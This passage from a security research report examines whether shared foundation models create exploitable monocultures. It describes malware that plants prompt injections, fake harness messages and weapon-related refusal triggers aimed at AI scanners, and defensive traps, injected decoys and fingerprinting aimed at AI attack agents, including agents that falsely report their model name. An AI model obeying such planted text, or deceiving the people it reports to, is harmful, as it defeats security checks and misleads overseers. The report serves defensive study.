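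LoRA is common and many owners leave the default system prompt in place, so these conditions are not unusual. Still, a preference for wolves is not a security flaw, and an attacker could hardly rely on a channel that stops working when the owner changes one line of instructions. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment is more worrying for security because it measured jailbreaks directly and worked between model families.

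### Which kind of sharing the results support

Two systems can share a provider, share weights or merely behave alike, and the attacker needs something different in each case.

| Result | Sharing it supports | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks often work again on the same hosted model (Dziemian and colleagues) | Same provider and model | An account with the provider |
| Attacks on a base work on its derivatives (Tan and colleagues) | Same weights | The base, and usually its identity |
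| Attacks on a backbone work on classifiers built from it (Arakelyan and colleagues) | Same weights | The backbone |
| Traits pass through unrelated data (Nief and colleagues) | Mostly same weights, under narrow conditions | Control of a model that generates training data |
| Injections built on a small Qwen model work on larger ones (Hofer and colleagues) | Similar behavior within one developer's models | A small open-weight model |
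| Training on harmless answers increases transfer (Angell and colleagues) | Similar behavior | The target's answers to ordinary questions |
| 250 documents plant a backdoor at any tested size (Souly and colleagues) | Same weights, or similar behavior through shared data | A way to get text into the training data |

The third premise is therefore best supported for derivatives of open-weight models. An attacker who develops attacks on the base model can expect a fair share of them to work on its derivatives. The premise is much weaker for the most robust hosted models, because attacks developed on small open-weight models rarely worked on them. An attacker will probably have to query those hosted models, or at least a model that is about as hard to break.

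Defenders who study AI attackers start from a better position. If a group runs an unmodified open-weight model, a defender can download the same model and doesn't have to rely on transfer or inheritance. If the group has fine-tuned the model, for instance to remove its refusals, the defender has the base but not the derivative, like the attacker in Tan and colleagues' work. The experiments on inheritance give some reason to expect that a weakness found in the base will remain in the derivative, but they tested jailbreaks, and a defender would be looking for text that stops or misleads an agent.

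## How attackers exploit weaknesses shared by AI defenses

A security tool that uses a language model to examine suspicious files gives the model text that an attacker wrote. Since early 2025, some malware developers have included messages addressed to the model, hoping it will classify the file as harmless or stop analyzing it. If the same few lines worked on many vendors' tools, this would be a clear case of an attack on a monoculture. So far, researchers have found many attempts but very little evidence that they succeed.

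### How text in a file reaches the model

A typical AI malware scanner extracts the readable text from a file, adds a question about whether the file is malicious, and sends both to a model as one stream of text. Programmers' comments have no effect when the file runs, so an attacker can use them for prompt injection without changing what the malware does. If the model doesn't strictly separate the question from the file, it may follow an instruction in a comment as though the analyst had written it (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*).

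Fetterman, of Cisco's threat research group Talos, examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favor in about 35 percent of test runs. That average could mean that every model failed about a third of the time, or that one model in three failed nearly every time. A tool can recover by asking again if its model only sometimes fails, but not if the model always fails, in which case every tool built on that model has the same problem.

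Whether scanners fail independently or together matters a great deal when several vendors check the same file. Suppose five vendors scan a new package in a public software registry, and text in the package fools each scanner 35 percent of the time. One vendor's alarm may be enough to get the package removed for everyone, so the attacker needs to fool all five. That happens about 0.5 percent of the time if the scanners fail independently, and 35 percent of the time if they always fail together.

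### Attempts in the field

The earliest case Fetterman describes is FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025 that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment telling AI models that the script was a harmless generator of prime numbers. Google's threat researchers reported that attackers were using the script. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Attackers can easily copy the comment without testing it, so its reuse isn't evidence that it works. Because the wording is identical, a single text search can find all ten scripts.

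Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) was the first public account of malware written to manipulate the AI model analyzing it. In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many vendors' scanners. The program, which its author named Skynet, contained text telling the model to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The researchers tried it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. Both models came from one company, so the test is weak evidence about models from other makers. Skynet looked like a prototype. It printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, and Check Point named no victim.

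A year later, criminals used the technique in a campaign called Hades. They put malicious versions of packages on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the first wave consisted of 37 files in 19 packages. A second wave followed on June 8, 2026, and SecurityWeek reported that the security firm StepSecurity had counted at least 29 affected packages. Many of the packages were for biological research. The malware stole passwords and access keys from developers and used them to spread.

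The security firms StepSecurity and Socket both found text in Hades aimed at AI scanners. StepSecurity found an instruction to classify the package as safe. Socket found fake system instructions at the top of a file, before the malicious code, along with material meant to trigger a model's safety rules. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes this material as text about nuclear and biological weapons. It quotes Socket's assessment that the text could cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines" that give a model the start of a file without marking it as untrusted. Socket added that ordinary detection rules and behavioral checks still worked.

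Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined six Hades packages within 30 minutes of their publication. It identifies the attackers' use of a JavaScript tool to upload Python packages as an immediate warning sign. Detecting this doesn't require a language model, so the quick response doesn't show whether the text would have fooled one.

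SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt, in a program that gives an intruder control of a Mac and can steal browser data and saved passwords. The program contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to look like they came from the harness that runs the analysis. They falsely indicate expired credentials, a full disk, exhausted memory and repeated failures, apparently to make the model abandon the analysis or cut it short. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the malware with high confidence to a group of operations aligned with North Korea. It identified no victims and reported no test of whether the messages fool a model.

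A month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, SentinelLABS reported that none of the site's static engines, which scan files without running them, detected it. Gaslight's fake messages can't explain why engines that don't use a language model missed it. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 vendors detected a sample.

In August 2026 ESET, a Slovak security company, described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to load further malware. In a comment, the attackers had written a request for help building a nuclear weapon, evidently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read the rest of the script. The group usually targets transportation and energy, and has handed targets to Sandworm,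 a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026).

ESET took the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defenses to include an AI system. That is plausible, because the group had also checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks. But ESET showed only what the attackers intended, and did not report any scanner that had stopped at the comment.

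### Refusal as a shared weakness

Provoking a refusal requires less knowledge of the target than the other tricks. Competing companies all train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with nuclear weapons. An attacker can therefore guess what will trigger a refusal without experimenting on a substitute model or relying on the kind of transfer that researchers measure in the laboratory. This makes the third premise of the monoculture argument, that someone can find a shared failure without access to the target, easier to meet for refusals than for most jailbreaks.

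Refusals can also disrupt security work even when nobody is trying to cause them. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security tasks and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, warns that a refusal can slow or halt an investigation run by AI agents. A person can take over, but the delay gives the attacker more time to finish the attack.

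Whether a refusal lets malware through depends on how the tool treats it. Suppose a model refuses to analyze a share *r* of the malicious files that contain alarming text, and misses a share *m* of the files it does analyze. A tool that treats refusals as clean results misses *r* + (1 − *r*)*m* of the files, while a tool that treats them as alarms misses only (1 − *r*)*m*. If *r* is 35 percent and *m* is 5 percent, the first tool misses about 38 percent of the files and the second about 3 percent. An attacker facing the second tool would do better to leave out the alarming text.

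The same reasoning applies to any number of tools. If ten scanners with ten different base models all refuse to read a file, this shared failure does no harm as long as each refusal raises an alarm.

Treating refusals as alarms has drawbacks. Models may also refuse harmless files, and software for studying pathogens or testing network security is especially likely to contain words that trigger refusals. Someone has to review these cases. ESET notes that attackers could also deliberately steer AI agents toward actions that need human approval, then exploit the delay.

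### Monoculture or poor design

The refusal attack is mostly a problem of harness design rather than monoculture, even though it could affect many products at once. Switching half of all scanners to another company's model would do little to protect them against a request that every model declines. Changing the harnesses so that a refusal triggers another check would stop the attack, even if the scanners kept their current models.

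Text that dictates a verdict is harder to classify. ESET blames an architectural weakness in today's language models, which process trusted instructions and untrusted content without a dependable boundary between them. All the leading models have this weakness to some degree, so in a broad sense they form a monoculture of design, which a buyer can't escape by choosing another vendor. The Skynet test shows that models can still resist a particular text, but the field cases don't show how many models do so or whether different models give way to the same texts.

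| What the text does | Field case | What tools must share for it to beat several of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dictates a harmless verdict | FRUITSHELL, Skynet, Hades | Models that obey similar instructions found in files |
| Provokes a refusal | Hades, UAC-0099 script | Similar safety training, and harnesses that ignore refusals |
| Imitates the harness's own messages | Gaslight | Similar harnesses |
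| Fills the space the model has for reading | A JavaScript package described by ESET | Similar limits on length |
| Sets off one provider's block | Leaked Shai-Hulud code | The same provider |

The JavaScript package repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before the model reached the malicious script. A tool that splits long files into parts could avoid this without changing its model.

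The last row of the table describes the closest thing in the field to an attack on a true monoculture. Hades descends from the Shai-Hulud malware family. Leaked Shai-Hulud code contained a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analyzing it, according to SentinelLABS, which does not report whether the string worked. If such a string worked, it could stop many customers' tools that send the file to Claude, but not tools that use only other companies' models. Anthropic could also remove the weakness for all its customers at once.

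### What defenders can do about it

The fourth premise is that an attack gains more than the defenders can recover, and attackers look weak on this point. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so even a low success rate might be worthwhile. But the model must be able to read the text, so other software can search for it. Fetterman concludes that the technique is always detectable. Someone still has to write a rule that recognizes the text, and attackers can vary the wording, but few legitimate scripts contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon.

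ESET recommends that no single model be allowed to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. It also favors combining several models with other methods. This advice suits ESET's business, since it sells products with many layers of detection, but the calculations about refusals also support it. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Markovic that some of the other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex models.

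Simple automatic checks stopped one attack from the same malware family as Hades. An intruder took over the GitHub account of a developer of gpt-pilot, an AI programming tool, and tried twice to add malicious code to the project. Both attempts failed because the code broke the project's formatting rules, StepSecurity's Ashish Kurmi told The Hacker News. However, the static engines on VirusTotal missed Gaslight at first. A tool that falls back on static analysis when its model fails is protected only if the static analysis recognizes the file.

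Bianco proposes a different remedy, which is to let security teams set their own limits on what their agents will discuss, and lift particular safeguards when authorized, instead of accepting the model provider's choices. This would prevent many refusals and make the defenses of one company's customers less alike. It would not stop text that dictates a verdict, because a model that never refuses can still follow an instruction to call a file clean.

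### Using a weaker model as a warning

Defenders can also benefit from weaknesses that models share. If an attack on a large model often works on a small one too, a defender can run each input through the small model first and check its response for signs of a jailbreak. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build a jailbreak detector in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

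Many AI services already use a guard, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A guard that reads only the user's prompt is fast but misses many attacks. In this study, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6 percent of the jailbreaks that one automated method had built against Llama-3-70B. A guard that also reads the large model's answer has more information but must wait for the answer, which took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

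Cai and colleagues first give the prompt to a very small model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, and have it write 20 draft answers. The guard then checks each draft together with the prompt, and the system also counts the small model's refusals as signs of harm. If more than 15 percent of the drafts are flagged or are refusals, meaning at least four of the 20, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model.

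The attack doesn't have to work on the small model every time. If each draft had an independent 30 percent chance of looking bad, the system would block the prompt 89 percent of the time. If that chance were 10 percent, the system would block it only 13 percent of the time. Real drafts are less independent, but the calculation shows why the transfer rate matters so much.

That rate varied widely between attack methods. Jailbreaks from the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 worked on a small model up to 88 percent of the time. For AutoDAN, which improves its prompts by imitating evolution, the highest rate was 53 percent and most were below 20 percent. The detector's results show the same gap between the two methods.

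| Comparison (smaller draft model) | Average cut in missed attacks |
|---|---|
| With the prompt-only guard, both methods | 32.4% |
| With the prompt-only guard, suffix search | 57% |
| With the prompt-only guard, AutoDAN | 7.7% |
| With the guard that also reads the answer | 17.4% |

The last figure, an average of 17.4 percentage points, has a standard deviation of 44.65 points, so the new detector must have missed more attacks than the existing guard in some comparisons. It was much faster, however, taking between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds.

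The detector accepted 98 percent of harmless prompts, about the same as the existing guards, so its false alarm rate was roughly 2 percent. In a separate analysis in the paper, it accepted 95 percent, a false alarm rate of 5 percent, at a slightly looser threshold. The two figures are somewhat inconsistent, because a looser threshold should cause fewer false alarms. A tool that checked 100,000 harmless inputs a day would raise 2,000 false alarms at the lower rate and 5,000 at the higher one.

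An attacker who knows which small model the defense uses could look for a prompt that fools the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different fragments, but they didn't test it. Their large models, from the Llama-3, Qwen1.5 and Phi-3 families, were also old by 2026. Results from the public competitions support the design, since attacks on robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. But the design needs a small model that is easy to fool, and two of the newer small models that Cai and colleagues examined were noticeably less sensitive.

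A malware scanner could use a small model in a similar way. The model would read each file, and the scanner would raise an alarm if the model refused or started doing something other than the analysis. The study covered only jailbreaks, so its detection rates can't be carried over to malware. The approach would also become less useful if developers made their models fail differently from one another.

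### What would demonstrate a shared failure

A convincing test would start with one malicious file that several security products detect, add the text while changing nothing else, and measure how often each product then missed the file. Without the original file for comparison, testers could easily blame the text for failures that have other causes. For example, a count of the VirusTotal engines that missed Gaslight can't show whether the text caused the misses.

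The products would need to run on several different base models, and the testers would need to know which model each one uses, though vendors seldom publish this. Ideally, some products would use the same model in different harnesses, and others would use different models in the same harness. If the misses depended on the base model, that would be evidence of a foundation model monoculture, but if they depended on the harness, the remedy would be better handling of untrusted text. The testers would also have to record each product's final decision, not just the model's reply, because a product can still raise an alarm when its model refuses.

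Each test would need many runs, because a model's answers to the same file vary. Even if the three products' answers varied independently, a text that fooled each product in 95 percent of runs would get past all three about 86 percent of the time.

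## How defenders exploit weaknesses shared by AI attackers

An AI agent that breaks into a network decides what to do next by reading login messages, file listings and error reports, all of which the defender can write. The attacker then has the same weakness as a company whose AI scanner reads files written by malware developers. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a defense called Mantis that exploits this weakness.

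Mantis runs decoy services, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins, beside the real ones. When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the reply that a person looking at the screen would not see. It waits until then because ordinary visitors have no reason to exploit the decoy, and because agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. In passive mode, the injection leads the agent into an endless series of pointless steps, which wastes its operator's time and money. In active mode, it leads the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

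The defense counted as successful only if the agent missed its goal and also followed the injected instructions. By that standard, Mantis worked more than 95 percent of the time against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The defender did not need to know which model the attacker was using. Since Mantis worked against models from two companies, it probably exploited a weakness the leading models share, their poor separation of instructions from other text, rather than flaws in one base model.

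CHeaT, the tool presented in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), offers 15 techniques, most of which don't use prompt injection. Some disguise valuable systems, some plant honeytokens (fake credentials or records that reveal an intruder who uses them), and some catch the agent in loops. CHeaT protected all 11 machines in the paper's tests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes its success to how heavily agents rely on the text they observe, which is true of agents running on any model. A few of the techniques exploit the way a model divides text into fragments, and these may work against fewer models because model families divide text differently.

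### Why planted instructions have become less reliable

Two of Mantis's creators later helped test prompt injection against newer models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) placed a well-known injection from a public benchmark on a decoy server to get the visiting agent to report which model it was running on. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 and four GLM and DeepSeek models attacked such servers 30 times and never reported the model they were running on. They sent 27 reports, but these were blank or contained a placeholder or a false name that the injection had supplied.

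In the 21 runs where nothing else revealed the trap, every agent identified the text as a prompt injection, and 12 also called the server a trap because of it. They kept attacking but told their operators. One suggested warning any other agents that reached the server. A failed injection can therefore be worse for the defender than none, because the attacker learns from it which server to avoid.

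The test used a published injection, which developers may have trained their models to resist, and the injection asked for a name instead of trying to stall the agent. The test therefore doesn't show how well Mantis's own injections would work today. Attackers also can't count on a complete fix, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

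### Traps that provoke a refusal

Malware developers have tried to make AI scanners refuse to read their files, and defenders can use the same trick on AI attackers. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tested this in July 2026. It built an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud account, with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths, and gave AI agents a low-privilege login. In some runs, it added one decoy secret containing a short text on a subject that models or their providers refuse to handle. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports that, across 152 runs with five models, agents gained full administrator access in 57 percent of runs without the decoy and 5 percent of runs with it.

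| Model | Outcome | No decoy | With the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |

The comparison runs had no decoy, so this trial can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. But an ordinary decoy probably doesn't explain the drop, because in a later Tracebit trial in a similar cloud environment, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs despite ordinary decoys.

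This defense depends on what attackers have in common. Text about dangerous biology stopped the Western models, while stopping the Chinese models took text in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects. Tracebit accessed the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and its example of a halted run ends with an error message from DeepSeek's service. If the service's filter stopped the run, the weakness would come from sharing a provider rather than model weights, and an attacker running a private copy of the same model would not have it.

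In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) points out that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit has not tested the method on models whose refusals have been removed. Removing refusals can be cheap, judging by the House committee chairmen's figure for one Chinese model. An attacker could also keep a model with guardrails and have the harness filter out the alarming text.

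### Finding out which model is attacking

A defender who knew which model was attacking could choose a suitable trap. Pasquini and colleagues designed their system, Shibboleth, to identify the model without giving the agent instructions that look like an injection. The agent has to provide information to get something it needs, as an office visitor fills in a form to get in.

One of their decoys is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An attack on it goes as follows.

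1. The agent finds a server that appears to hold access keys for electrical substations.
2. To open a session, it must name the model it runs on. The server rejects badly formed names, placeholders and the names of retired models.
3. To get the keys, it must write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.
4. When the server has accepted the last text, it releases the fake keys.

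Shibboleth treats the name an agent gives as declared evidence and the agent's writing as behavioral evidence. Declared names need careful handling because 32 percent of runs included at least one false name. Over 123 attempts, an agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in 69 spellings, and gave its true name only once. Shibboleth therefore takes the first name that is properly formed, belongs to a language model, and isn't on a list of names that agents commonly borrow. On the three decoys that asked for a name, this rule identified the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for taking the first name given.

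If no declared name passes, Shibboleth tries to identify the model from its writing. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to sequences that few texts contain, and averages the results into a list of numbers *f* for the attack. It has a similar list *T*ₘ for each known model *m*, and an overall average *μ*. It picks the model with the largest cos(*f* − *μ*, *T*ₘ − *μ*), meaning the one whose writing departs from the average in the direction most similar to the attack's. To add a new model, the defender only needs to record a few attacks by it.

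| Evidence | MCP server | Second decoy, a change-approval desk |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | 45% | 54% |
| Both | 91% | 92% |

These are the shares of runs in which Shibboleth picked the right model out of 15. A random guess would be right about 7 percent of the time. Accuracy with both kinds of evidence stayed between 90 and 92 percent when Pasquini and colleagues tested on a harness or type of task left out of the training data.

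A separate decoy identifies the harness by how it handles routine events. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords before passing them to the model, so the decoy leaks three credentials in different forms and records how they come back. It also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one by one. It identified the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the model may have contributed to the result for that harness.

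Attackers who know about the method can tell their agents to give a false model name. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to do this, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent. The combined method's accuracy also fell, because it accepts any valid name. Accuracy from writing alone fell only from 81 to 77 percent. The combined method recovered to 79 percent when it accepted a name only if the defender had writing samples from that model.

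That repair worked because the false names all belonged to models outside the test. An agent that claimed to be one of the 15 known models would get past it, and the defender would have to identify the model from its writing alone. The 77 percent figure comes from six models doing a single task, whereas identification from writing alone was correct only about half the time in the main test.

An earlier method, Trace, identifies a model's family from the commands an agent types on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it was right in 98 percent of sessions. Its test was easier than Shibboleth's because it used a single scenario and seven models from seven families, while Shibboleth had to distinguish closely related models such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Trace doesn't identify the harness, but it needs no declared name, so an instruction to lie about the name would not affect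 it directly.

### What fingerprinting implies about monoculture

Fingerprinting works only if models behave differently. Pasquini and colleagues measure this difference as *δ*, the average distance between the answers that different attackers give to the same request, which is zero if all models behave identically. For two attackers, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible answer. Suppose one model gives a short answer 90 percent of the time and a long one 10 percent, while another gives a short answer 30 percent of the time and a long one 70 percent. The distance is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. A defender who considers the two models equally likely could identify the right one from a single answer 80 percent of the time.

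Other studies tell agents apart by their behavior. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the models behind browser agents from what they do on a website, and *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) distinguishes ten agents by how they work through problems. The second study also finds that similar models, and models trained on one another's outputs, have more similar habits.

These results suggest that attackers are not all interchangeable, but models that write differently can still fall for the same trap and share other habits. On the MCP server, 13 of the 15 models at some point identified themselves as the same retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 as GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data or that some models learned from others' outputs. A visitor that identifies itself as a retired model is therefore quite likely to be an AI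 agent, though not necessarily that model.

### Decoys that work on many models

Some defenses don't require the defender to know anything about the attacker's model. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested one in November 2026. Before any attack, two Claude agents study a web application's source code, predict where an attacker will strike, and plan decoy pages and fake credentials. During an attack, a program with fixed rules monitors the traffic. If a visitor opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted places, the program sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, called the shadow.

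The test used two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and the public attack framework ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

| Attacker and tasks | No defense | Planned decoys | Planned decoys, extra rules and live decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
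| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros include attacks that worked but that the defense had moved to the shadow, where they did no harm. With planned decoys alone, ARTEX broke into the shadow on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The program usually recognized ARTEX after about six requests, in less than half a minute.

Roh and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the planned decoys were valid. They did not try simply blocking the requests that identified an attacker. In 17 of the 31 valid runs, the identifying request was an attack on a predicted place, and a firewall with the same information might have stopped it without any decoys. The test also gave the attacker a separate entrance, so the program could always identify which requests were the attacker's. Outside the test, the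 program would treat an intruder who changed addresses as a new visitor.

Two similar systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, leave the real target accessible and rely on the agent choosing the bait instead. Roh and colleagues report that AgentSnare prevented all real break-ins on 15 tasks, while AgentTrap only reduced attack success from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) included the kind of comparison that Roh and colleagues lacked. An agent running on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters tried to export records from a server. Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions in which the server leaked a real access key, 20 with the leak closed, and 20 in which the server leaked a fake key that triggered a block when anyone used it.

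| Condition | Records exported | Attacker detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key planted | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all the prevention that the study could measure. The fake key added detection, which is still useful because it lets defenders block an intruder before it finds another way in. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true export rate under either defense could be as high as 16 percent. Decoys work best where the attacker has to look anyway. In two earlier sessions with a larger model, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys beside it, and the agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records.

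In a later trial, the same small Qwen model ran both the attackers and a legitimate agent. The legitimate agent had the correct key but used one that looked leaked instead, and the defense cut it off. A company whose own agents share a model with its attackers can expect its agents to fall for some of the same traps. Ghifiardi recommends temporary blocks for this reason. Tracebit suggests choosing refusal texts that affect only models the company doesn't use.

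Planted credentials also catch people. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that human testers in a study by the security company Horizon3.ai fell for them about 37 percent of the time. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's summary of the same study, compares 47 people with 21 AI models from ten providers and concludes that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons. A trap that catches both people and many different models doesn't depend on a shared base model, though a shared model may make its success more predictable.

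### Attackers who expect a trap

Most of these trials tested agents that had no instructions for recognizing decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested an agent with and without such instructions. The agent, which ran on three open-weight models, one each from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families, had to decide whether services on a network were real or honeypots. With ordinary instructions, it recognized 19 percent of the honeypots. When the instructions also explained the known signs of these honeypots, it recognized 97 percent and mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7 percent of the time.

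The signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, so the difference lay in how the models interpreted them. For one industrial protocol, all three models missed all 72 honeypots without the extra instructions, even though the models came from different developers. With the instructions, two of them caught all 72 and the third caught 50. An attacker can therefore fix a weakness that several models share just by changing the harness's prompt.

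However, the result applies to well-known honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues used three popular open-source products whose telltale signs researchers had already published, and the instructions included a rule for classifying them. A decoy built for one company would have no published signs. Popular honeypots are also a monoculture that attackers can exploit. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that identified 7,605 honeypots on the internet with a single packet each, and they found flaws that let an attacker disable one honeypot product and falsify what another reports.

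Recognizing a trap doesn't always protect the agent. In five runs of Roh and colleagues' experiment, ARTEX identified one item as a decoy but presented another planted secret as genuine in the same report. An agent can also be too suspicious. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, let attacking agents skip machines that looked like honeypots, which helped them spend their budget on real ones. But a defender who knows this can make real machines look like decoys so that agents skip them.

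In October 2026, Tracebit tested nine kinds of deception against AI attackers in 773 runs on seven models. One was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. *Making attacking agents pay* (Tracebit, 2026) gives the report's effect on four of the models, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. They reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. False warnings like this may help defenders more as attackers teach their agents to avoid traps.

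### Aiming at the most common model

The defenses differ in how much they depend on what attackers share.

| Defense | What it relies on | Likely effect if attackers switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis | Models that follow text they find | Depends on how well the new model resists injection |
| CHeaT | Mostly trust in what the agent reads | Small for most techniques |
| Refusal traps | Similar safety training or the same provider's filter | Large |
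| Shibboleth | Differences between models | The defender may need new writing samples |
| Decoys with a shadow | Attackers who probe predicted places or decoys | Probably small |
| Planted credentials | Attackers who use keys they find | Probably small |

When a defense, such as a trap, works much better against some models than others, the share of attacks it stops depends on which models attackers use. To calculate that share, multiply each model's share of attacks by the defense's success rate against that model, then add the results. Suppose three models account for 60, 25 and 15 percent of attacks, and a trap stops 90, 30 and 10 percent of each model's attacks, respectively. The trap stops 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.63, or 63 percent of all attacks. If the models' shares shift to 20, 40 and 40 percent, the same trap stops only 34 percent.

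The trap weakens because attackers move away from the model it targets, not because the market becomes less concentrated. The shift lowers the Herfindahl index from 0.445 to 0.36, but if the shares had changed to 15/60/25 instead, the index would have stayed at 0.445 and the trap would still have stopped only 34 percent of attacks. A concentrated market helps a defender only while the defender targets the model most attackers use. A trap that stopped half of all attacks, whatever the model, would stop fewer attacks than the specialized trap before the shift and more after it.

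Fingerprinting could make specialized traps less vulnerable to such shifts. Suppose a defender has one trap per model, and each trap stops 90 percent of attacks by its target model but only 20 percent of attacks by other models. If the defender identifies the right model 90 percent of the time, the traps stop 83 percent of attacks (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), regardless of what share of attacks comes from each model. Shibboleth analyzes its evidence after the fact, so choosing a trap during an attack would take further work.

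Tracebit's October trial shows how large the real differences can be. Each model attacked two environments, one with ordinary decoys and one with all nine deceptions.

| Model | Runs that reached an objective with all nine deceptions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 0 of 40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's Astra | 8 of 10 |

Tracebit sells this kind of defense, and its results come from only ten runs per model. But it reports that more capable models are harder to deceive, which is against its own interest. An attacker who switched from Kimi to Astra would have removed most of the traps' benefit to the defender. But Astra took 81 minutes per run, compared with 9 for Kimi, and completed fewer than half as many objectives, so the traps still gave the defender more time to respond.

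### Providers as a point of control

The strongest models in that trial are hosted, so an attacker who uses one to avoid traps depends on a provider that can see the agent's requests and close the account. Closing the account stops the agent in every network it is attacking, including those with no traps. OpenAI has published examples of such bans, as Tracebit notes in an article on decoys. If a defender records which model wrote a distinctive text on a decoy server, and when, the provider may also be able to find the account by searching its logs for that text.

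A ban works only until the attacker opens another account or steals a customer's access key. If the attacker reaches the model through a reseller, the provider may see the reseller's account instead of the attacker's. An automatic filter would stop some attacks sooner, but it can hinder defenders. Tracebit could not test Anthropic's Fable model because its safeguards blocked the attack tasks. Pasquini and colleagues left out the most capable proprietary models for similar reasons, except Claude Opus 5, which they used through a program for vetted researchers. The published trials therefore provide relatively little evidence about the strongest hosted models.

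If an attacker runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek on private hardware, a bank that traces the attack to that model can't get the developer to cut off access. Traps matter most in this case, because they work on the defender's own network. They may also keep working for longer, since the developer can't patch the attacker's copy.

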